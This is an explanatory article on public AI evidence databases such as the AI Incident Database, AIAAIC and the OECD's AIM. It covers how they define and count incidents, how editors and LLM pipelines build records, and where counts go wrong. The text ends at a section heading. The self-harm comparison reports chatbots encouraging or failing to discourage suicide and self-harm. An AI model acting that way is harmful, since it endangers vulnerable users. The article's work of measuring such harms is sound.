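# Living evidence databases for AI risk and who curates them

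## What the databases record and who runs them

An AI evidence database is a public collection of structured records about artificial intelligence. Some record harms that AI systems contributed to, while others record the risks that researchers have described, the computing power behind individual models, or how well models do on tests. Governments, researchers and journalists use numbers from these databases to argue about how dangerous AI is and how fast it is advancing.

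Each database has a curator, the person or organisation that decides what enters it and how to describe each entry. Curators keep working on a database after publication, which distinguishes it from a one-off report. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed to US securities regulators. It used snapshots (fixed, dated copies) of three incident databases from 1 and 8 September 2026, so its results do not reflect the changes made to the databases since then.

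A database is "living" when its curators commit to continually adding and revising entries. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), for example, charts yearly totals from one incident database, and its editors warn that totals for past years keep changing, so the charted figures may differ from current ones. The word "living" comes from medicine. In a systematic review, researchers gather and appraise all the studies that bear on a stated question, using a method they set in advance. In a living systematic review, they also follow a published protocol to repeat the search continually and update the findings as new studies appear.

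A reader who finds a number from one of these databases in a policy paper therefore has reason to ask what the database includes, who checks it, what changes later, who pays for the work, and who else relies on it.

### Incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in November 2020, according to its *Blog*. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a small organisation, exists to run it. The database's *About* page lists three voting board members and two incident editors, executive director Sean McGregor and lead editor Daniel Atherton, who decide on submissions and maintain the records. Anyone may submit a news article or a court filing, but much of the material comes from Atherton. The Collaborative credits him with 902 new incidents and 3,336 reports, and the next named contributor, Khoa Lam, with 93 and 417.

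Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an AI incident as an event of alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a role. This definition is an inclusion criterion, a rule that an item must meet to enter the database. For example, they count it as near harm when a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, so that event can be included. They usually exclude an event in which the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked.

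The same guide distinguishes reports, which are source documents, from incident records, which are the editors' own short accounts of single events. An incident record can have many reports attached. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* page lists Incident 37, which covers a recruiting tool that Amazon reportedly developed between 2014 and 2017 and that allegedly showed gender bias in ranking applicants. Editors have attached 34 reports to it, so counting reports instead of incidents would count this event 34 times.

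AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, is the work of Charlie Pownall. The AI Incident Database (AIID) credits him on its *Related Work* page among the people who were already collecting such cases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes AIAAIC as a manually curated collection. Its scope is wider than AIID's because it covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, and controversies as well as incidents.

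Software does most of the selecting for the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation made up mainly of high-income countries. The project entered its first phase in 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents* page. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a sequence of automated steps that use large language models runs every day on news that a commercial platform called Event Registry has already grouped into events. The models sort those events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The OECD defines an incident as an event that has led to harm and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD does not independently verify the news articles, and it still labels the monitor a beta version.

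The hazard category in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* includes entries that AIID's editors would not record as incidents. The monitor's list for 29 September 2026 includes a McKinsey estimate that AI and automation could force about 11 million American workers to change occupation by 2035. It also includes a fraud in Taichung, where renovation contractors allegedly used AI-generated progress photos to get money out of homeowners. The forecast and the fraud each count as one entry in the combined total.

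Calculating a rate from an incident total also requires dividing by exposure, the amount of use during which incidents could have happened. Aviation has a good measure of exposure in passenger miles. The AI Incident Database (AIID), in the introduction to its criteria, cites an 81-fold fall in air deaths since 1970 after adjusting for passenger miles. AI has no agreed equivalent. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that AIID's incidents in the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024, and he also noted how widely people had taken up AI over the year. The count alone cannot show how much of the rise came from more use and how much from more danger per use.

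### Risks

Unlike an incident database, which records past events, the MIT AI Risk Repository catalogues risks that other authors have already written about. A research group called the MIT AI Risk Initiative first described it in a 2024 preprint. Each entry is a single risk taken from a source framework, a published document that lists AI risks. Allmendinger and colleagues put the total at 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks in November 2026. That total depends on how many frameworks the researchers have found and how finely each one divides its subject, so it describes the literature and isn't a count of separate dangers.

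The Initiative codes the entries with taxonomies, or fixed sets of categories, so that they can be compared. Its causal taxonomy sorts risks by the entity that causes them, by intention and by timing. Its domain taxonomy has seven broad domains and 24 numbered subdomains, such as 1.1 (discrimination) and 2.2 (security vulnerabilities). Amazon's recruiting tool would fall under 1.1. Because the categories describe kinds of harm, researchers can apply them to incidents and company filings as well as to published risks, as Allmendinger and colleagues did.

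The MIT AI Risk Initiative runs several related collections, including a map of measures for reducing risk and a map of laws and governance documents. It describes them all as living datasets and advises users to check the current pages before giving exact counts. One of them, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, uses large language models to classify AIID's reports along five taxonomies, according to the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026). The tracker therefore adds classifications to AIID's material but lacks any incidents that AIID's editors missed. It is easy to mistake for a fourth independent source of incidents, but a journalist who found the same trend in both would have only one piece of evidence.

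### Training compute

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, keeps a database in which each record is one machine learning model. Its *AI scaling* page lists over 3,700 models from 1950 to the present, with an update on 24 November 2026. The database's documentation, *Data on AI Models* (2025), still gave the size as "over two thousand" in the summer of 2026.

The most cited field is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. Epoch classes a model as large-scale when its training took at least 10²³ FLOP. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 10⁸ seconds to do that many, a little over three years. A thousand such machines would finish in about 28 hours if they could split the work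 perfectly. The total is the same either way, so Epoch can use it to compare models trained on very different hardware.

Epoch's database has subsets for large-scale, frontier and notable models. Frontier models ranked among the top ten by training compute when they were released, and notable models meet Epoch's criteria for importance. Models outside these subsets appear only in the full list, including some that Epoch's staff found while researching other topics, such as AI for biology. A count of the models in Epoch's data is hard to interpret without knowing which subset it covers.

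### Capabilities

Model capability trackers differ from the other databases because their main product is a calculated score. The curator chooses a set of tests, runs them or collects the results, and combines the results into one score per model.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, also from Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability on a common scale. Readers can then compare two AI models that have no benchmarks in common, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks each was tested on.

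METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports a time horizon for AI models. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can run, and the model may finish much sooner than the person would.

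Artificial Analysis is a company that tests commercial and freely downloadable models. It averages the results of several evaluations into its Intelligence Index and also publishes the models' prices and speeds. All three trackers can revise an old model's score even if the model hasn't changed, because the score depends on the tests and how the tracker combines their results.

### Sizes, dates and licences

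The record numbers in the AI Incident Database (AIID) can overstate its size, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicate records. On 19 September 2026, the newest entries on its home page were Incident 1697 and report 7977, but the database may have held fewer than 1,697 incidents and 7,977 reports.

The best available count is from March 2026, when the MIT tracker showed 5,499 processed reports on 1,366 distinct incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The number of reports had apparently reached 6,173 by 14 May, a figure that McGregor used in the title of a talk at the *Workshop on AI Incident Management* (2026), held by NIST, the US standards agency. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives 1,460 incidents in April. That may well also be a record number rather than a count, since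 Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 1471 as the first number that editors added in May. Atherton counts 148 new incident numbers from then to the end of July. Adding these to the March count suggests a little over 1,500 incidents by August, and more if the tracker was lagging behind AIID in March.

AIM has about 17,991 entries, more than ten times as many, but much of the difference comes from what the OECD counts. In April 2026, 5,312 of AIM's 14,530 entries were hazards. Allmendinger and colleagues screened AIM's entries for actual harm, merged duplicates across all three incident databases and excluded events before 2016. This left 6,129 incidents from AIM and 2,872 from AIID and AIAAIC combined.

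A database's licence determines how others may reuse its data. A Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY) lets anyone reuse the material with credit. The ShareAlike version (CC BY-SA) also requires adaptations to be released on the same terms. *Safety Incidents*, an outside dashboard that draws on the AI Incident Database (AIID), gives CC BY-SA 4.0 as the licence for AIID's data. The MIT licence on AIID's *Contact and Follow* page applies to the project's open-source software. In the table, a dash means there is no confirmed value.

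| Database | Unit recorded | Curator | Start | Latest size and its date | How entries arrive | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Incident record with attached reports | Responsible AI Collaborative | 2020 | 1,366 incidents (March 2026); 6,173 reports (May 2026) | Public submissions, which editors review | CC BY-SA 4.0 (data); MIT (software) |
| AIAAIC | Incident or controversy | Charlie Pownall | 2019 | — | Manual selection from public sources | — |
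| AIM | Incident or hazard | OECD | 2023 | About 17,991 incidents and hazards (September 2026) | Daily LLM pipeline over news | OECD terms and conditions |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Risk from a source framework | MIT AI Risk Initiative | 2024 | 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks (November 2026) | Researchers extract risks from published documents | CC BY 4.0 |
| Epoch AI's models database | Machine learning model | Epoch AI | — | Over 3,700 models (November 2026) | Epoch's research and outside suggestions | CC BY |
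| Epoch Capabilities Index | Model's score across benchmarks | Epoch AI | 2025 | One score per model; total — | Epoch combines benchmark results | CC BY |
| METR time horizons | Task length at 50% success | METR | 2025 | One estimate per model; total — | METR's own tests | — |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Model's average score | Artificial Analysis | — | One score per model; total — | The company's own tests | — |

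## Deciding what counts as an AI incident

Aviation distinguishes accidents, which cause substantial damage or loss of life, from incidents, which only make an accident much more likely. *Defining an "AI Incident"*, from the AI Incident Database, gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out and an accident if it burns them.

Curators of AI databases have not agreed on a definition of "incident". AIID's editors use the word for both harm and near harm. The OECD uses it only for actual harm and classifies near harm as a "hazard". AIAAIC also collects controversies, which may involve no demonstrated harm. The same event can therefore count as an incident in one database but not in another.

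### AIID's five questions

AIID's editors add to their rules as new kinds of cases arrive. In version 2 of the editors' guide, dated 1 October 2026, Atherton and McGregor condense the decision into five questions:

1. Is there a specific event? It can be a single occurrence or a traceable series, but a trend or a general criticism is not enough.
2. Is there an identifiable AI system? Editors don't need to know the exact model, but the source has to establish that AI played a part.
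3. Did the AI system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm or credible near harm? A person, property or an institution has to have suffered, or nearly suffered, more than ordinary inconvenience.
5. Is the evidence adequate? At least one source has to support the essential facts.

Editors use a but-for test to decide whether AI helped to cause the harm. They ask whether this particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the only or main cause. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a company whose AI programme exposes employee data because ordinary access controls fail. The data would have leaked whatever the company planned to do with it, so the leak is outside AIID's scope. Deliberate misuse is within scope, so a fraudster's deepfake can be an incident even if the software worked as its developer intended.

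The harm can be physical, psychological, financial, reputational, political or environmental, and it need not be severe. An unjustified account suspension may qualify. The decision often depends on whether anyone used the AI's output. A citation invented by a legal drafting tool becomes an incident if a lawyer files it in court, but editors normally treat it as a product error or an issue if the lawyer catches it in a private draft.

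To classify an event as near harm, editors look for a chain of events that could easily have caused harm and something outside the AI system that stopped it. For example, a bank employee might step in just as a customer is about to send money to a voice-cloning scammer. Because built-in safeguards don't count as outside intervention, AIID's records contain little evidence about how often they prevent harm.

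Under the guide, editors also normally leave out forecasts, general criticism of a product, errors confined to testing or private drafting, security demonstrations that harm nobody, and routine downtime. They also leave out stories in which AI is only a label or a destination for data, and aggregate claims that they can't break down into identifiable events. They can still include any of these if the source documents a concrete event that passes the five questions. They would not include the McKinsey estimate about American workers, which AIM lists as a hazard.

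### Issues and variants

A source that fails the test may still enter AIID as an issue, which is an alleged harm or near harm that has not yet happened or been detected. McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed this category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), two years after AIID's launch. By then, the editors had more than 300 incidents and a growing backlog of reports that seemed important but described no harmful event. In a blog post on the change, McGregor and colleagues listed three of these reports, which covered a Chinese AI "prosecutor", the risks of deepfakes in online relationships, and small changes to street signs that fool machine learning algorithms.

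McGregor and colleagues modelled issues on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of computer security flaws. Security teams can fix a listed flaw before an attacker exploits it, and the researchers wanted issues to give people who deploy AI the same kind of warning.

The hardest case the editors described involved at least nine reports about Israeli security forces using facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors knew of no Palestinian whom the system had misidentified. They could have treated the system's existence alone as a harm to privacy and non-discrimination, but the human guards might have imposed the same harms without it, so the case might have failed the but-for test. Classifying the reports as an issue kept them in the database without settling the argument, but it also left a serious human rights allegation out of the incident total.

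The same checkpoints show why variants are needed. A variant is a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident, with similar causes and harms, so editors can file it under that incident. Without this category, if someone reported every misidentification, the editors would have to process each as a new incident, and they didn't have the time. McGregor and colleagues proposed numbering variant 2 of Incident 37, for example, as AIID:37.2. They expected generative AI to make the number of incidents rise almost vertically, since one model can repeat the same failure thousands of times.

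Where editors use variants, an incident total is closer to a count of distinct failures than a count of the times people were harmed. But Atherton and McGregor let editors create a new incident when a variant would obscure different actors, places or official responses.

### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The OECD's definitions come from Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. An event is an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four classes of harm:

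- (a) injury or harm to people's health
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of laws on fundamental rights, labour rights and intellectual property
- (d) harm to communities, property or the environment

An event is a hazard if it could plausibly lead to any of these.

The classes are broader than they first appear. Perset and Aranda place psychological harm under health, and financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation under property. Damage to an individual's reputation, hate speech and misinformation go under rights. An incident can happen before anyone uses the AI system, because training a model on proprietary material could infringe copyright. Most of the harms that AIID's editors recognise would therefore fit the OECD's scheme.

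The schemes differ on near misses. Perset and Aranda classify them as hazards, along with AI-related risks that could lead to incidents. The word "plausibly" in the definition of a hazard has no numerical threshold, so a car that nearly hits a pedestrian and a forecast of job losses can both count as hazards.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to harmonise AIID's "issues" with the OECD's "hazards", but version 2 of the guide still has a category called "issues". Renaming it would not have aligned the two sets of definitions, because the OECD counts near misses as hazards, while AIID counts them as incidents.

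### AIAAIC's incidents and controversies

AIAAIC's definition of an incident depends partly on publicity. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2025 version, which defines an incident as a sudden event that comes to public notice as some kind of disruption, loss or crisis and that caused or could have caused harm. An older version, quoted in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025), did not mention harm. The emphasis on publicity fits the database's origins. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to its entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools (*AIAAIC Repository*).

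AIAAIC lets the public submit controversies as well as incidents. On its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, the curators ask for cases "driven by or relating to" AI, algorithms or automation. A case can relate to these technologies even if it would have happened without them. The curators are particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where a lack of transparency contributed to a backlash, so a secretive system can be a candidate even if nobody has shown that it hurt anyone.

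Not every AIAAIC entry is an incident. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a study of harms from speech generators, lists four types of entry: system, incident, issue and data. Agarwal and Nene counted 905 incidents in AIAAIC and 657 in AIID on 5 May 2024, though AIAAIC's record numbers had already reached 1449. Two months later, *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) put the repository at more than 1,500 incidents and issues. Treating that total as a count of incidents would probably overstate them by more than half.

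Agarwal and Nene also questioned whether some of the incidents should count. For example, they thought Adobe's training of its Firefly image model on competitors' images might or might not qualify, depending on the definition. They used an earlier OECD definition that didn't mention intellectual property. The 2024 version does, so the Adobe case is now more likely to count as an incident under the OECD's definition.

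### Five cases under three rules

The table applies the three sets of rules to five cases. An asterisk marks a verdict inferred from the curators' definitions and stated scope. The other verdicts follow Atherton and McGregor's guidance for that kind of case.

| Case | AIID | OECD | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a wrong answer that nobody relies on | Usually an issue or a product error | Hazard if such an answer could plausibly cause harm; otherwise neither* | Not an incident; a controversy if it causes a public backlash* |
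| A bank clerk stops a voice-clone scam | Incident, as near harm | Hazard, as a near miss* | Incident if it becomes public* |
| Researchers demonstrate a vulnerability in a laboratory | Issue | Hazard if an attack could plausibly cause harm* | Probably not an incident; possibly an issue* |
| A class action alleges that a hiring tool is biased | Incident if there are traceable decisions about applicants; otherwise an issue | Incident under class (c) if the discrimination happened* | Incident or controversy* |
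| A chatbot service goes down | Outside scope unless it causes consequential harm | Incident if it leads to one of the four harms; hazard if it plausibly could* | Incident if it causes or could cause harm* |

The clearest disagreement is over the voice-clone scam. A hundred such scams, each stopped by a different clerk, could add a hundred incidents to AIID but only hazards to AIM. The hazard classification is debatable, though, because a customer who believed a relative was in danger may have suffered psychological harm. Perset and Aranda count that as harm to health, which would make the scam an OECD incident too.

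AIID's definition covers alleged harm, so its editors can record the class action before a court rules on it. The OECD's definition covers events that lead to harm and doesn't mention allegations. A strict reading would mean waiting for the court's findings, but the OECD classifies news stories without independently verifying them.

The outage is hard to classify because it is unclear how much harm is enough. Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to treat thousands of user complaints as proof of harm. The OECD sets no minimum loss for an ordinary incident, and financial loss counts as harm to property, so the outage might qualify if a shop lost a day's sales because its chatbot was down.

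### One event or many

Curators who agree on what counts as harm could still reach different incident totals, because they must also decide where one event ends and another begins.

AIID's editors treat a lawsuit, recall or apology as a later stage of the original event. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice becomes another report on the same incident. When a class action brings an incident to light, the editors date it from the first documented harm if possible, and otherwise from the filing date. AIM adds articles to an existing event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. A collision, the lawsuit over it and the eventual settlement could therefore be one incident in AIID and three in AIM.

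Coordinated campaigns are harder to divide into incidents. AIID's editors can record a campaign as one incident if the same people use the same tools against the same targets for the same purpose. They can also create a separate record for one part of it, such as a deepfake, if that part has its own date, victim or consequences. Both records may be useful to a researcher, but adding them together counts the deepfake twice. Paeth and colleagues describe one record for Russia's use of AI to erode Western support for Ukraine, and another for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president.

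Some harms have no clear boundaries. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues could not establish exactly when the faulty components came into use or when the harm ended. They also saw a tension between treating the scandal as one incident and treating each family's experience as its own. If the scandal is one incident, it adds the same amount to the total as a minor collision.

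Sidhu and colleagues list three open problems: how to decide when an incident begins and ends, whether to count a repeated failure as one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes to many people.

### The April 2026 comparison

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* compared AIID and AIM in April 2026. It listed 1,460 incidents in AIID, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM. AIM's incident total was more than six times AIID's, though the AIID figure may be a record's ID number rather than a count. McGregor co-wrote the paper, so the comparison was not an outside audit of AIID.

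The researchers pointed to the way AIM gathers news to explain why it counts more incidents than AIID. AIM can split one event into several entries when coverage continues for more than four days, and it picks up composite narratives, which are articles about a pattern or a group of cases. AIID has some composite records too, but its human editors try to filter for discrete incidents. Near misses can't explain the gap, because AIID's editors include them and the OECD doesn't, which by itself would make AIID's total larger.

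The researchers looked for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. In AIM they found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite narratives, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

AIID had two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite narratives. The researchers used a language model to estimate that the 12 records represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all of them from two composite records. The safety tests may not qualify under version 2 of AIID's guide, which by default excludes failures that stay inside testing. Atherton and McGregor apply the new guide mainly to new and revised records, so older ones may not all meet it.

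Researchers have proposed that analysts define the harm they want to count before they turn to a database. Their template is called SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. In an example about self-harm, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots, and the opportunity arises when a user seeks support about suicide or self-harm. The risk event is a chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

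The analyst then estimates the trend in exposure (here, the number of conversations in which the harm could have happened) and the trend in harm per unit of exposure. The analyst uses these two trends to place the question in one of five categories.

| Category | Harm per unit of exposure | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Steady or rising |
| Mitigating | Steady or falling | Rising |
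| Concentrating | Steady or rising | Falling |
| Receding | Falling | Steady or falling |
| Unclassifiable | Too uncertain, or exposure is | Too uncertain, or harm is |

The researchers estimated that conversations related to self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those with a harmful response rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of the total fell from about 60% to 33%. They classed the trend as mitigating, but with a probability of only 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

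Those estimates depend heavily on figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots behave similarly. The incident databases supplied only a minimum for the amount of harm, far below the estimates in millions, and were useful mainly for showing what individual cases looked like. The researchers also could not use the method to classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed ones go unreported.

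### Broad or narrow criteria

The best argument for broad criteria is that near misses can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for this. Broad criteria may also encourage disclosure. McGregor and colleagues argue that if countries penalise companies for failing to disclose incidents, a category below "incident" would let companies report an event first and classify it later.

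Narrow criteria can favour harms that are easy to prove. If a secret scoring system rejects an applicant, the applicant may never find out why. AIAAIC could record such a case because of its interest in opaque systems, while AIID's editors would need evidence of a particular decision.

Broad criteria can inflate totals, because the number of actual harms is limited but journalists and consultants can publish any number of forecasts, each of which could be counted as a hazard. Researchers also need a consistent rule to compare years or countries. Precision matters even more where a definition creates a legal duty to report, and the laws that Sidhu and colleagues reviewed generally define narrower categories of serious incident.

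The April comparison argues that so many AI harms go unreported that even a database with some inflated counts probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm. That may be true of a total, but it doesn't make the trend reliable. In the comparison's own self-harm search, AIM's entries rose almost tenfold while the number of distinct cases rose from one to three.

Curators can avoid much of this conflict by collecting broadly and counting each category separately. AIM's users can already filter out hazards, and AIID keeps issues apart from incidents. But AIID's incident total includes near harm, so a researcher would have to separate near misses from actual harms to compare that total with the OECD's. A harm taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes harms that have happened from those that might, but in 2024 it covered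 only 214 of AIID's more than 750 incidents.

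## Collecting, checking and coding incident reports

Once curators have settled on a definition, they have to find reports, work out which ones describe the same event and record what happened. AIID's editors do most of this by hand, while the OECD has automated nearly all of it for AIM.

### How AIID's editors build a record

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to first save the submitted source as a report, with its full text, author and dates, and then create or update the incident record it supports.

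Before filling in the report form, the editor checks for duplicates by searching existing records for the names of companies and systems, alternate spellings, places, court cases and distinctive phrases from the source. If the event is already in the database, the editor attaches the report to the existing record. If the editor can't tell whether the event is already there, they should keep the report and ask for a second opinion.

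For a new incident, the editor chooses a baseline report, which is the source that establishes the basic facts. It need not be the first one published. Editors prefer sources in this order:

1. a public primary document, such as a court filing or a recall report
2. an independent news report with clear sourcing and a stable web address
3. a specialist or local source with facts that aren't available elsewhere
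4. a first-hand social media post, if it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it

If two sources are equally good, editors take the earliest one that isn't behind a paywall, so that readers can check it.

The editor then dates the incident, preferably to the day of the harmful event. The next choices are the first known harm in a continuing episode and the first identifiable event in a series. Failing these, the editor uses the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, then the date of the first public report of harm, and finally the publication date of the baseline report. A chart of incidents by year therefore mixes several kinds of date and shows some harms later than they happened.

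Editors have to qualify disputed claims in titles with "allegedly" or "reportedly", and they keep the qualifier if the company settles without admitting wrongdoing. They can drop it once a court or regulator formally finds a violation. A description of about 500 characters covers the event, the AI system's part in it and the harm.

Editors then add tags that identify the system, its developer, its deployer (whoever used it) and the people harmed. They pair specific tags with general ones, such as "Waymo LLC" with "Automated driving system developers", so that researchers can find similar cases. Editors aren't allowed to guess. If a law firm doesn't reveal which chatbot invented its citations, an editor can't enter OpenAI just because ChatGPT is popular. Totals for individual developers therefore leave out cases in which nobody has named the tool.

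Before publishing, the editor checks the title and description against the baseline report. Editors may use AI tools for research, but must open the source to confirm any date, quotation or link that a tool suggests. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors revise the record or remove it from the incident collection.

### How AIM's software builds a record

The OECD has used the following process since November 2024. None of the steps requires a human editor.

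1. **Collection.** Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. AIM retrieves the events tagged with AI concepts, such as facial recognition, which come to about 1,000 a day.
2. **Filtering.** GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reads a summary of each event and removes those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. The larger GPT-4o then classifies the rest.
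3. **Voting.** The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
4. **Description.** Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, type of harm and severity. It works from three articles by different outlets, which the software selects by the outlets' rankings in their own countries.
5. **Merging.** The software looks for similar events already in AIM, and o3-mini decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

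The OECD gives an example of how the vote can change a label. GPT-4o classifies an event as an incident based on its summary, but the models classify two of the event's three articles as hazards. AIM therefore lists the event as a hazard, by two votes to one.

Voting works well against random mistakes. Suppose a model classifies each article correctly 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent. At least two of three articles will then get the right label about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The real improvement is probably smaller, because newspapers often reprint the same agency story and the same model reads every copy.

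The three articles may also correctly receive different labels. One might report that a robot injured a worker, while the other two discuss whether it could injure more workers. The vote would then classify the event as a hazard, even though a worker was injured.

To find similar events, the software converts each summary into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then calculates the cosine similarity of each pair of vectors, *a* and *b*:

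cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The software sends o3-mini the ten closest matches, and the model makes the final decision.

### Late articles and other errors

AIM's daily run covers events from the previous one to four days, which gives newspapers time to report a story and Event Registry time to group the articles. After that, only the similarity check can connect a later article to the original entry. A summary about damages and a company's legal defence may not closely resemble a summary about the collision that led to the lawsuit. The most serious incidents may be the most likely to produce duplicate entries, because journalists follow them for longest.

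Duplicates can also appear on the same day. On 4 December 2026, the OECD's *AIM* list had two entries for the same fall in the price of Bitcoin to below $50,000. Both entries linked the fall partly to fears that AI could break Bitcoin's cryptography. The software had coded one as economic harm affecting the general public and given the other no harm type or affected group.

In another entry, dated 5 December, a scammer used AI-generated photos to target an 81-year-old man in Miaoli, Taiwan. Bank staff and police stepped in before he lost any money. Under the OECD's definitions, a near miss like this is a hazard, but the software labelled it an incident, even though its explanation described the harm as averted.

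In November, the software made a different kind of mistake by generating contradictory accounts of a warning from the police commissioner of Hyderabad. In the generated summary on the OECD's *AIM* list, hackers' use of AI agents had already resulted in significant financial fraud, but the generated explanation classified the event as a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred.

These examples don't give an error rate, but readers can find such mistakes because AIM publishes an explanation with every label. Two categories that appear in the explanations, "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use", are missing from the OECD's published method. The OECD has apparently changed the models' instructions without updating its description of them.

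### Ten entries a day or thirty

In its methodology for AIM, the OECD puts the output at "around 10" incidents and hazards a day in one place and at an average of 30 in another. Readers can check both figures against the totals on the OECD's public list.

The list held about 18,935 entries when the newest was from 10 November 2026 and about 19,660 when the newest was from 5 December, an increase of about 29 a day. It grew more slowly earlier in the year, from 14,530 entries in April to about 17,991 in late September, or between 19 and 23 a day depending on the date of the April count.

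The higher figure therefore fits recent months, and the lower one is probably out of date. However, these are net changes and may include older entries that the OECD added or removed as it reclassified its archive.

At 30 entries a day, about 970 of the 1,000 events that AIM examines should be unrelated. Even if the models wrongly let through only 1% of those, about 10 of the 30 daily entries would be false.

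The OECD published accuracy figures for the classifier it used before November 2024. In the OECD's *Event Registry data*, 89% of the examples the classifier flagged were real incidents (its precision), and it found 90% of the real incidents (its recall). The test set contained 245 incidents and only 94 other examples, so these percentages imply that it wrongly flagged about 27 of the 94. Its developers had deliberately chosen examples that resembled incidents, so it should have done better on ordinary news. It was much worse at identifying the type of harm, with a precision and recall of 57%. The OECD's current methodology has no equivalent figures for its language models.

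### Coding by hand at CSET

Coding an incident means assigning it to categories in a taxonomy, such as type of harm or sector. Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown centre, did this by hand for part of the AI Incident Database (AIID). Two annotators classified each incident independently, according to the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page. Colleagues then reviewed the annotations, and a random selection went through a further quality check before publication.

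The annotators answered dozens of questions about each incident, many with "yes", "no" or "maybe". *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) explains that these questions were meant to establish four elements: an entity, a harm to it or a reasonable chance of one, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. A driverless train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 did not qualify, because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check. An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 did qualify, because its software had struggled to recognise a jaywalker.

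Annotators agreed more often about tangible harms, such as injuries and financial losses, than about intangible ones, such as discrimination. Hoffmann and Frase describe an AI-powered camera at a Scottish football match that kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this an inconvenience, while others might argue it distressed the fans or the referee. The researchers eventually stopped separating intangible harms that had happened from those that could have happened, partly because AIID's reports often lacked the detail needed to tell them apart.

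CSET worked slowly, annotating about 12 incidents a month between June 2022 and June 2024, and stopped after nearly 300. AIM now adds that many entries in about ten days, although its software collects far less detail about each one.

### The classifier behind the MIT AI Incident Tracker

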